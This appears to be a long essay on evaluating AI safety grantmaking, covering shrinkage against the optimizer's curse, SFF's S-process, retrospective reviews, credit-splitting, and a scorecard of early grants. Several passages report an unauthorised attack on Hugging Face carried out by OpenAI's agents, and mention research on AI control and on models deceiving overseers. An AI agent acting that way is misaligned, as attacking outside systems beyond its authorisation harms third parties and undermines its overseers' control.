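Counting in researcher-years lets the funder compare two ways of getting research without knowing how much a year of research reduces the risk of catastrophe. To compare the programme with a lobbying campaign, the funder would have to guess that figure. Sempere (2021) had the same difficulty in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He estimated that a grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, had cost about 7 cents a view, and he thought even 30 cents would be cheap. But the grant's value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which he couldn't measure.

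### The optimizer's curse

Even if a funder overestimates projects as often as it underestimates them, its estimates for the top-ranked projects will mostly be too high, because overestimated projects are more likely to reach the top. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It resembles the unilateralist's curse, but it can affect a single funder comparing many projects.

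The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves an estimate towards what the funder would have expected before seeing it, called the prior. Karnofsky recommended this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), using a formula that Dario Amodei had worked out for GiveWell:

corrected value = (m/v + e/s) / (1/v + 1/s)

The corrected value of a project is (m/v + e/s) / (1/v + 1/s), where m is the average value of projects of this kind, v is the variance of their true values, e is the estimate for this project, and s is the variance of the estimate's error. Suppose these projects are worth 1 on average, with a variance of 1, and a funder estimates that one is worth 10, with an error variance of 9. The corrected value is (1 + 10/9) / (1 + 1/9), or 1.9. If the funder estimates a hundred projects with the same error variance and picks the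 one with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 8.9, but the project will be worth only about 1.8 on average.

When all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, though fewer projects meet the funding threshold. The order can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. If a project has an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 1, its estimate shrinks to 2.5, so it should rank above the project with an estimate of 10.

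Karnofsky also used the formula to discount extravagant claims. He took a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and supposed that someone claims a project is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The corrected value is X/(X² + 1), which falls as X rises above 1. A claim of 10 is corrected to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01.

This result depends on assuming that true values follow a bell curve. In the earlier example, a project really worth 10 would be nine standard deviations above the average, so the funder has practically ruled out hits before reading a proposal. If values are lognormal instead, GiveWell's formula applies to their logarithms. If the prior and the error are equally wide on that scale, a claim 100 times as large gives a corrected value ten times as large. A funder who believes that impact is heavy-tailed should therefore discount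 bold claims heavily without dismissing them. This may reconcile the 2011 essay, which preferred strong evidence of a lot of good to weak evidence of far more, with Karnofsky's case for hits five years later.

Choosing the prior is the hard part. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from the whole set of options. A funder with several hundred estimates could do the same, but it would also need to know how large its errors usually are. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, objects that funders can learn this only from past estimates paired with measured results, which they rarely have. His own guess at the chance of a brain emulation in his lifetime went from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 before he settled on 1 in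 1,000. He advises funders to prefer projects that look good under several different models and to consult experts who think in different ways, an approach that is vaguer than a formula but doesn't require inventing a prior.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) combines several people's estimates without requiring them to agree. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed its method, the S-process, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The S stands for "simulation", because an app shows how the money would flow under different inputs.

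The fund calls its assessors recommenders. Each one states how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, and how that value falls as the applicant receives more. The funder, usually Tallinn, decides how much money each recommender will control. *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Mowshowitz, 2024), which draws on the author's experience as a recommender, describes a program that then cycles through the recommenders. At each turn, it gives $1,000 of that recommender's money to the applicant where they now think it would do the most good. The program stops when the money runs out, and the funder can still adjust the result.

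Suppose three recommenders control $100,000 each. One thinks the first dollar to a long shot is worth 10, and that the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $200,000. The other two think the long shot is worthless. All three value the first dollar to a reliable institute at 4, falling steadily to zero at $2 million. The enthusiast gives the whole $100,000 to the long shot, because even the last of those dollars is worth 5 there, compared with at most 4 at the institute. If the fund had averaged the three opinions, the long shot's first dollar would have been worth 3.3. The institute's next dollar would still have been worth 3.4 after it had received all $300,000, so the long shot would have received nothing. The funder can still limit the long shot to $20,000, for example, by giving the enthusiast only that much to allocate.

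Real funding rounds show the same pattern. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had six recommenders in its main track and three each in tracks for freedom and fairness. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the freedom track supplied $1,002,000 of the $1,014,000 recommended for PIBBSS, a research organisation, and the main track supplied the rest. In 2024 the fund recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, all from the freedom track, although two recommenders publicly opposed the grant. The fund also includes a simulated recommender based on the average of all the recommenders, but in 2025 this accounted for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended.

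Relying on enthusiasts makes the optimizer's curse worse because, as with ARPA-E's reviewers, a larger group includes more people who champion a project mistakenly. Shrinking each recommender's estimates would help, but it would also reduce support for real hits.

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund normally have to persuade a speculator before the recommenders consider them. Speculators are a separate group who can make grants without waiting for the round, and the fund says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one of these grants. If the recommenders later approve of a speculator's choices, that speculator gets more money to grant. This gives speculators quick feedback, but like the Future Fund's pay for regrantors, it rewards them for guessing what other grantmakers will like.

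Recommenders have too little time to make careful estimates. In 2024 each had well over 100 applications to assess and directed roughly $1 million. Mowshowitz read most applications once, and even for the most promising ones he rarely spent more than an hour on the phone. He was most confident when someone he trusted vouched for a project or he could check an impressive achievement himself. He admitted that this favours insiders and didn't know how to prevent it. After the next round, Mowshowitz (2025) again called the process "highly time constrained" in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*.

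The form of the estimates also affects how much applicants ask for. Recommenders once had to describe each value curve with three numbers, one of which was the amount beyond which more money would be useless. A charity that asked for $500,000 could therefore get its first $100,000 more easily than one that asked for only $100,000. By 2024 recommenders could draw more flexible curves and value the first $100,000 highly without supporting the rest. Mowshowitz still thought recommenders took too few risks, partly because organisations had to keep justifying their existence and gained little from an unusually large success.

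### Reviews after the grant

Few people have reviewed a whole set of AI safety grants in retrospect. Sempere did so for the Long-Term Future Fund's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, after the grantees had at least two years to produce something. The fund had published some of its reasoning when it made the grants. For instance, Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) explains how the fund allocated $875,150 among 21 grantees. Sempere searched for each grantee online, without consulting many other people, and compared what he found with what the fund had hoped for.

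| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six unclear cases had gone equally well, the share would be 74%. Sempere first suspected that grantees with no visible output had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find. He put the success rate at 30% to 40%, which disappointed him, though he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The figures don't show whether it was, because a project can do everything its backers expected without being a hit. He also observed that grantees who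 had already done similar work seemed to do much better.

Manifund has published a less formal review of its regrants, *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025). It describes three that Richardson considered excellent: the first money for Timaeus, $37,000 for the newsletter ChinaTalk, and $9,000 for a survey of AI safety research by Gavin Leech. Richardson had recently joined Manifund's staff and called his verdicts "low-confidence hot takes". He did report, however, that Leech's survey got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous year's, that a planned version for policymakers never appeared, and that one of the regrantors who had paid for it was less enthusiastic about the grant than Richardson was.

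Other reviewers survey people in the field or evaluate funds. Open Philanthropy has asked people in the field what influenced them to work on these problems. Such a survey can reveal the effect of a blog or summer course that wouldn't appear in any grant report, but it misses anyone whom the same blog or course put off, and respondents may misremember what influenced them. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, evaluates funds so that donors can decide which to trust. Such an evaluation can show whether a fund makes decisions carefully, which is useful to donors who can't wait to see whether its grants produce hits.

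### Judges, timing and the counterfactual

A reviewer who works for the funder knows more about its grants but also has more reason to judge them favourably. Richardson asks readers to donate to the programme under review. Sempere was independent of the fund, but he knew people in the field and left out five grants worth $195,000 because of perceived conflicts of interest. Most people who understand this research well enough to judge it will have similar ties, so a funder may need to hire scientists from neighbouring fields and pay for the time they need to learn the subject.

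The best time to review a grant depends on what the reviewer wants to learn. After two years, a reviewer can see whether a team published its research, but can't yet see whether anyone used it. After ten years, the research may have proved useful, but people will have forgotten why the funder chose it. A funder that keeps its records can review the same grants at both points.

The reviewer then has to estimate what would have happened without the money. ChinaTalk's subscribers rose from 26,000 to 51,000 after its first regrant. But it had reached 26,000 with two part-time staff and $35,000 a year, and it later received money from others too, so the regrants can't account for all of the growth. Comparing ChinaTalk with similar newsletters that found no such funding would give a better estimate. The estimate also depends on a large donor's plans. Mowshowitz valued METR's work highly but gave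 less weight to large grants for it because he expected METR to find money elsewhere.

### Dividing the credit

Most successful projects have several funders. Leech needed $8,000 for a basic version of his survey. He received $9,000 from Manifund's regrantors, $5,000 from Open Philanthropy and $12,000 from other donors. If a reviewer treats the other donors as one contributor and asks what would have happened without each contributor, none gets credit for the basic version, because the remaining money would still have paid for it.

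The same question can also lead donors to claim far too much credit. GiveWell imagined a charity that asks 50 million donors for $1 each, on the condition that all of them give. Each donor could claim to have caused the whole result with $1.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids both problems. It credits each funder with the average of what it adds on arrival, taken over every possible order in which the funders could arrive. For the basic version of Leech's survey, half the credit goes to the regrantors and half to the other donors. Open Philanthropy gets none, because its $5,000 was too little on its own and the other contributors never needed it. The shares always add up to one project, which makes the method suitable for comparing funders after the fact.

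The Shapley value is less suitable for deciding what to fund. It does not account for the order in which funders gave, although an early grant can attract later ones. It would also give a funder credit for joining a project that already had enough money, even when that funder could have done more good elsewhere. Before making a grant, a funder should ask what other funders will do.

### Counting failures as well as hits

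Reviewing only the winners makes almost any funder look good. If fifty grants differ only by luck, the best three will still average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and a reviewer who studies them will probably find plausible reasons for their success.

In *How many hits does hits-based giving get* (2016), Peter Wildeford proposed a way to include failures when evaluating a portfolio. He would take the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, add up the good their hits had done, divide it by everything they had spent, and compare the result with a charity that gives cash to poor people. He worried that a funder with poor selection would in effect be giving at random, and that the famous successes reflected survivorship bias. He offered $1,500 to anyone who could answer the question to his satisfaction.

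This design spares evaluators from measuring the small successes. If the hits alone repay all the spending, the portfolio was worth it unless some of the other grants did great harm.

By March 2017 a volunteer had taken on the project, and Wildeford and a colleague had changed the plan. The volunteer would rank the twenty largest funders of foreign aid, including government agencies, by how hits-based they were, then choose five from each end. From each funder's ten largest grants, the volunteer would pick two that seemed likely to have had the most impact and two that seemed average. Wildeford and his colleague would rank all 40 grants without knowing who had funded them. They expected this to take 70 hours and raised the payment to $2,000.

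The new plan prevented the judges from favouring a funder they admired. But a funder's ten largest grants may include few long shots, and choosing the two most promising brings back the bias towards winners. In August 2017 Wildeford reported that the project wasn't feasible. Most of the foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that existed typically began after 2000.

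AI safety is young enough to avoid this problem. A reviewer could use Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, to list forgotten projects as well as famous ones. The database doesn't include what funders have kept private, such as the proposals they turned down and what they expected from the ones they accepted.

### A minimum design

To make a sound review possible, staff should record before each grant what would count as a hit, how likely they think one is, and what they expect to happen if they don't fund the project. Otherwise a later reviewer has to guess what "as successful as expected" means, as Sempere sometimes did when he found the fund's reasoning opaque.

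The reviewers should then examine every grant that anyone nominates as a hit and a random sample of the rest, scaling up the sample's results to represent all the grants it was drawn from. A random sample alone would probably miss the hits. If 2 grants in 100 are hits, a sample of 20 will contain neither of them 64% of the time. At least two judges from outside the funder should score each project separately, preferably from a description that leaves out who funded it and who recommended it. They should contact the grantees, since a web search misses unpublished work.

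The funder should also track what happened to applications that narrowly missed its bar. If most of them went ahead with other funding, its own grants probably made less difference than it thought. If the ones that went ahead did as well as the projects it funded, its choices among borderline applications added little. The comparison is imperfect because another funder may have picked the best of the rejected proposals, but it gives some idea of what happens to projects the funder rejects.

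A review like this of 100 funded projects and 100 declined ones would cost $80,000 if two judges each spent two hours on every project at $100 an hour. That is about 0.2% of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. The sample would be large enough to compare how often funded and declined projects reach milestones, but not how often they become hits. The funder could publish the totals and keep the individual verdicts private, as Sempere did, so that people don't suffer for reasonable gambles that failed.

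## What early AI safety grants achieved

No large AI safety funder appears to have published a review like this of its early grants, but most of the main grants are now old enough to judge roughly. A reviewer would want to know what the funder hoped each grant would achieve, what the grantee produced, whether someone else would have funded the grantee, and where the grantee stands in 2026. Most of this information comes from funders and grantees, who both benefit if the grants are judged successful.

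### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme

Elon Musk's $10 million paid for most of the field's first large round of grants. The Future of Life Institute announced about $7 million for 37 teams, including Open Philanthropy's contribution, and set aside another $4 million for whichever areas later looked most promising (*$11M AI safety research program launched*). Reviewers invited roughly a quarter of the 300 applicants to submit full proposals (Tegmark 2015, *AI grant results*), so about half of those finalists won grants. Their projects ranged from software that learns people's preferences by observing them to a study of human control over weapons. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes the round as an important step in developing a new field.

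Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the programme after a year and a half. By then, the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI grants, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably wouldn't have happened otherwise. These 13 were 35% of the 37 projects. Eight other grants went to people in the effective altruism movement who would probably have done similar work anyway.

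About eight of the 37 projects were below the cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to add its $1,186,000. Six went fairly well and two made less progress than expected. If its money paid for only those eight, each project that went fairly well cost it about $200,000. But the Future of Life Institute might have funded some of them anyway by making other grants smaller. Dario Amodei, who joined the review panel as Open Philanthropy's adviser, may have made as much difference as the money. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten of them advanced, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy's staff thought those four would probably not have won funding without him.

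Open Philanthropy also wrote in the review that it had become more worried about researchers describing their existing work as AI safety to get funding, then carrying on as before. Its judgments were tentative because staff hadn't studied the projects in depth. The review was not independent, since Dewey had helped to run the programme before he joined Open Philanthropy, and Future of Life Institute staff read the review before publication.

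One of the smaller grants shows how hard it is to trace later achievements to this money. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced a grant of $49,310, enough to pay a part-time researcher to work on AI forecasting for about a year. Grace and her colleagues went on to survey hundreds of AI researchers about when machines would outperform people, and other researchers still cite the results. That is a lot of attention for a grant of this size, but no one has measured any other effect.

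Paul Christiano received a grant to study how an AI system could act as its human operator would want without consulting the operator each time. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on human judgments, which companies later used to build chatbots. This may be the most influential research by anyone in the programme, but Christiano was working at OpenAI by then and would probably have done it without the earlier grant. People disagree about whether the method made AI safer, since it made chatbots much more useful, which encouraged companies to build more powerful ones.

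### MIRI's research and its turn to campaigning

Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI came closest to the kind of bet Karnofsky described. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to review recent MIRI research on the mathematical foundations of reliable AI. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand it. The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One summary of the advisers' discussion compared everything they had reviewed to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems.

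MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. At that rate, the 18 months under review cost about $2.5 million, or between $800,000 and $2.5 million for each year of student-level work. This exaggerates the cost, because the reviewers saw only five results and MIRI did other things with the money. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against MIRI, but a donor had no obvious way to check its claims of progress.

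Open Philanthropy considered giving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $1.5 million a year for two years, but settled on a single grant of $500,000. It thought its assessment might be wrong, and it wanted to support an organisation that had been explaining the problem of AI alignment since at least 2001. A year later, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced $3.75 million over three years, after one outstanding machine-learning researcher praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical overall, but it now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". ARPA-E's directors had similarly favoured proposals with one enthusiastic reviewer.

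In 2019, Open Philanthropy granted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $2,652,500 in general support over two years, which brought the three grants to $6.9 million. It made a further grant in 2020. In December 2020, Nate Soares, who led MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI later explained that this push had focused on new, engineering-heavy research, so its failure doesn't directly confirm what the 2016 reviewers said about the older mathematical work. But MIRI also said that nobody, including its own researchers, had made much progress compared with what was needed.

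In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. It now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans. MIRI (2025) says its work that year centred on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In an anniversary post, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) say that the book won praise from people as different as Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and that a congressman held up a copy during proceedings in Congress.

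MIRI raised $3.4 million in a fundraiser that ended in December 2025, short of its $6 million goal, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Early in 2026, Moskovitz gave it $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. These gifts roughly tripled its reserves.

MIRI's later fundraising is weak evidence that the early grants to it succeeded. MIRI raised more than twice as much in a few months as Open Philanthropy had given it from 2016 to 2019, which meets the usual test of follow-on funding. But the new donors were funding a public campaign, and the early grants had mostly funded research that MIRI stopped prioritising. It also seems unlikely that the early grants kept MIRI running until it found a better use for its staff, because in 2016 MIRI expected other donors to cover most or all of its existing budget.

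People also disagree about whether the campaign helps. In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream AI researchers dismiss the whole subject. One MIRI staff member dissented from the new strategy, arguing that MIRI would contribute more in the long run through research. A commenter on the announcement feared that it would discourage others from technical work. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, partly by getting people interested in it. If he is right, most of that effect came before Open Philanthropy's grants.

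### Two university centres

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Its leader, Stuart Russell, had co-written a standard AI textbook. In *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016*, Open Philanthropy said it hoped the centre would make AI safety a respectable part of computer science and help researchers enter the field. The grant was a fairly safe bet by Karnofsky's standards. Staff gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their advisers.

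The case that this grant made a difference is unusually good. Russell had other research money, including $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, but most of it was already committed or soon would be. Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't announce the centre without substantial new funding, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide much soon. However, he had applied for a large government grant and might have won it.

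CHAI's researchers developed the idea that an AI system should be uncertain about what people want, which gives it a reason to let them correct it or switch it off. Former students went on to work on the subject at companies and other universities, and Anca Dragan, one of the centre's original investigators, later led AI safety work at Google DeepMind. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a second grant of $11,955,246 over five years, more than double the annual rate of the first. The renewal shows only that the funder was satisfied. CHAI seems to have had less effect on how companies train their models, since they mostly adopted simpler methods than the formal ones it studied.

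In January 2019 Open Philanthropy made a bet on policy by giving Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The grant was ten times as much per year as CHAI had first received. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had headed the US intelligence agencies' advanced research office. He hired analysts to study AI and national security for American officials, who had few independent sources of technical advice on the subject.

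CSET had influence within three years. Its analysts published detailed studies of the supply chain for advanced computer chips, and several people, including Matheny, moved from the centre into the Biden administration, which restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. CSET's work probably helped officials design the restrictions, but the government had been tightening controls on Chinese technology companies for years and might well have acted without it.

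It is also hard to say whether the restrictions made AI safer. They may have given American companies more time to be careful, or intensified competition with China and pushed Chinese companies to build their own chips faster. CSET may therefore have changed an important decision without reducing the risk of catastrophe. It still advises policymakers, and Toner, the former OpenAI board member, became its interim head in 2025.

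### Redwood Research and METR

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, received about $20 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021 and 2022. Its first large project tried to train a language model never to write a story in which someone got hurt. If that had worked, the same approach might have prevented rarer and more serious failures. In 2022 Redwood's researchers reported that they had fallen well short of that goal. The next year, anonymous critics on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Redwood had produced too little for its budget and had too few experienced researchers.

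Redwood then switched to studying "AI control", or ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to evade its developers' safeguards. Its 2023 paper attracted other researchers to the subject, and the UK government's AI Security Institute set up a team to work on it. Open Philanthropy's unrestricted support probably made this change easier. If a funder had tied the money to the first project, or stopped paying when it failed, the more useful work that followed might not have happened.

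METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021. Open Philanthropy's first grant to ARC, in 2022, was only $265,000. Most of ARC's work was theoretical, but a team under Beth Barnes tested what AI models, including the then-unreleased GPT-4, could do on their own. In December 2023 the team became a separate organisation. METR soon attracted much larger gifts, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors most of whom had not been involved in AI safety before. The early grants may have helped METR reach the point where others wanted to fund it, but METR was unlikely to stay short of money for long.

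The clearest evidence that anyone uses METR and Redwood came in August 2026, when OpenAI let three researchers from the two groups into its headquarters to investigate a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* called METR's 91-page report the most comprehensive account yet of the break-in. Without METR and Redwood, OpenAI could have hired a computer security firm, but few such firms had much experience studying how AI agents behave.

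OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could examine. It limited METR's inquiry to the week of the attack, although the wider episode lasted two months, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. The grants had produced people a leading company was prepared to call on, but hadn't given them any power to demand answers.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, criticises the investigation as part of a coordinated effort to win support for slowing AI development, and points to the investigators' links with effective altruism. Those links are a good reason to want other investigators as well, but they don't show that the findings were wrong. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI also concluded in its own report that a group of its agents had carried out an unauthorised attack.

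### Training researchers, and three small grants from Manifund

MATS, a training programme that began at Stanford in the winter of 2021–22, pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for several months. Open Philanthropy gave it several million dollars over its first few years. In a survey that MATS published in 2024, more than three quarters of the former participants who responded were working on AI safety. Some former participants went on to start organisations, including Apollo Research and Timaeus.

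These are good results for a training programme. But MATS accepts only a small share of its applicants, and many of the people it accepts would have found a way into the field without it. The survey also came from an organisation that was still raising money. A better test would compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If most of the rejected applicants also became safety researchers, MATS may have mainly helped people start sooner or do better work.

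Manifund's account of its 2023 grants has the same problem. It argues that because giving is hits-based, "looking at a few successes can prove the value" of its programme. Manifund had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rank its past grants, and included six of the model's top eight among the successes it describes. Besides Timaeus, three of its examples are particularly relevant to AI research, and all the claims about them are Manifund's own.

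Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them, received $335,000 from Manifund's regrantors. It had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so it would almost certainly have existed without this money. Manifund says Apollo has grown from eight people to about forty and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Manifund also estimates a tenfold return on its grants, but it bases this on Apollo's later funding, roughly $20 million that it believes Apollo raised from investors in 2026.

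Neuronpedia received its first $2,500 in July 2023, when it was a game about the inner workings of neural networks. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, received $25,000, enough for six months of work. The two projects came together, and Manifund says that researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use Neuronpedia's tools to study what happens inside AI models. Bloom went on to lead work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. This is perhaps the best case for small grants among these examples, because the money came early and the tools' users could have chosen others.

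The third grant was even smaller than Bloom's. Rob Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, received $7,200 in October 2023 to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". If follow-on funding were a fair measure and all of it were due to the grant, the grant would have returned nearly 280 times its cost, five times the return Manifund claims for Timaeus. But Eleos studies what people may owe to AI systems, not how to prevent those systems from causing a catastrophe.

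### One closure and one change of purpose

The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had led at Oxford since 2005, closed in April 2024. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute had recommended $1.5 million for a centre under Bostrom to study AI policy, and Open Philanthropy later gave the Future of Humanity Institute much larger sums. Former staff blamed the closure on a long conflict with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which in 2020 had stopped the institute from hiring or raising money.

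A funder could hardly have predicted from the institute's research that the institute would close this way. The grants also paid for people who continued their work elsewhere. The institute's AI governance group became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021. The closure was therefore a smaller loss than it looks, although donors who wanted a permanent centre at Oxford didn't get one.

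Ought, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, got its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2018, for $525,000. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, wanted to find out whether people could answer hard questions by dividing them into small parts and giving each part to a worker who didn't see the whole. If so, people might be able to supervise an AI system on tasks too difficult for any of them to check alone. Ought's experiments didn't produce a supervision method that AI companies use. Its staff turned to building Elicit, an AI tool that helps researchers find and summarise papers, which became a separate company in 2023 with $9 million from investors.

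Elicit may be a success for science, and Stuhlmüller still hoped that it would improve reasoning about AI. But by then investors were eager to fund AI tools, and other companies were building similar ones. For AI safety, the money produced some early experiments and a team that mostly moved on to another problem.

### The scorecard

The table summarizes these judgments and adds Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. The amounts for Ought and ARC cover only their first grants, and those for Redwood and MIRI exclude later grants.

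| Grantee, amount and date | Clearest result | Would others have paid? | In 2026 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute programme, $7 million, 2015 | 43 papers by early 2017 | Not for most of it | Programme finished | Some work relabelled |
| Future of Humanity Institute, $1.5 million of that, 2015 | AI policy researchers | Partly | Closed in 2024 | No lasting home at Oxford |
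| MIRI, $6.9 million, 2016–19 | Mathematical theory | Partly | Campaigning, well funded | Research plan failed |
| CHAI, $17.5 million, 2016 and 2021 | Trained researchers | Probably not so soon | Second grant at or near its end | Little effect on companies' methods |
| OpenAI, $30 million, 2017 | Board seat until 2021 | Probably | Leading AI company | May have sped up AI |
| Ought, $525,000, 2018 | Elicit | Investors did later | Work continues in a company | Left its original problem |
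| CSET, $55 million, 2019 | Advice on chip exports | Not on that scale | Still advising officials | Policy may not reduce risk |
| Redwood, $20 million, 2021–22 | Research on AI control | Unlikely | Investigated OpenAI's agents | First project failed |
| ARC and METR, $265,000, 2022 | Tests of leading models | Yes, soon after | Investigated OpenAI's agents | Companies control access |
| MATS, several million, 2022 on | New researchers | Partly | Still training people | Many might have entered anyway |
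| Apollo, $335,000, 2023 | Tests for deception | Already had | About forty staff | Manifund came late |
| Neuronpedia and Bloom, $27,500, 2023 | Research tools | Unclear | Tools in use at AI companies | Funder's own account |
| Rob Long, $7,200, 2023 | Eleos AI | Unclear | Assesses AI welfare | Different goal |

### A few hits or steady field-building

Most of these grantees did roughly what their funders hoped, at least for a few years. That is a much higher success rate than in a portfolio where nine grants in ten achieve nothing. One explanation is that the grants were never such long shots, because a funder who pays for a university centre can usually expect one to be set up. The sample is also skewed, because these are the grantees people remember. Reviewers of the Future of Life Institute's programme had a complete list of its projects, and only about a third stood out, even in the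 judgment of people who had helped to run it.

The grants also depended on one another. Christiano had a grant from the 2015 programme, then founded ARC, where METR began. MIRI helped to set up a shared office for other safety groups, including Redwood. MIRI also employed Evan Hubinger, who later mentored Jesse Hoogland at MATS. Richardson describes how Hubinger used what he learned about Hoogland there when he gave Timaeus some of its first money through Manifund. At least three funders and a training programme could therefore claim Timaeus as their success, and some of MIRI's value may lie in the people it employed rather than its research plan.

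The record of early grants looks more like steady field-building than a few hits. Each grant made the next one easier, by giving a researcher some experience or a new funder someone to ask. A funder who missed any one of these grants would probably have lost less than the list of later achievements suggests, because many of the same people would have found another way into the field. METR and CSET are the best candidates for individual hits, but METR soon had other donors and CSET's effect on the risk from AI is uncertain.

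Advances in AI also did much to build the field. MIRI said it turned to campaigning partly because the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the public and politicians far more willing to listen. Thousands of people would have become interested in AI safety after those releases even if nobody had made a grant in 2016. The early grants probably helped most by giving these newcomers experienced researchers and working organisations to join.

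### Influence and measured risk

Papers and trained researchers are the easiest results to count. MIRI's book got public attention. METR, Redwood and Neuronpedia achieved more than that, because people with their own reasons to be careful have used their work. CSET may have changed a government's decision. But nobody has measured how much any of these grants reduced the chance of a catastrophe, and a funder can't work it out from these results.

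The Hugging Face inquiry illustrates the gap. METR and Redwood investigated an attack that neither had prevented. OpenAI published a plan to improve its security at the same time as METR's report, but it might have made the same changes without outside investigators. To show that the inquiry reduced risk, someone would have to identify a safeguard that OpenAI adopted because of the inquiry and show that it stopped a later failure.

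The 2015 programme and the listed grants to MIRI, CHAI, CSET and Redwood cost about $106 million together. By the same calculation as for the OpenAI grant, they would match Karnofsky's safe grant if they lowered the chance that everyone on Earth dies by one in 150,000. Even that very good return would be too small for any survey of researchers or count of papers to detect. People who think the field pushes AI companies and governments in the right direction can easily believe that the grants did at least that much, while people who think it has helped to speed up AI, or distracted people from better plans, can conclude from the same record that the grants did harm.

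## Whether long-shot funding still suits a large field

The early grants went to a field with very little money. In 2015, the two AI safety institutes with known budgets had a little over $2 million between them. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone published AI safety grants worth about $400 million. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, up by more than half.

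The table gives rough totals for AI safety funding, based on funders' grant lists and public statements. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit, and the OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast |
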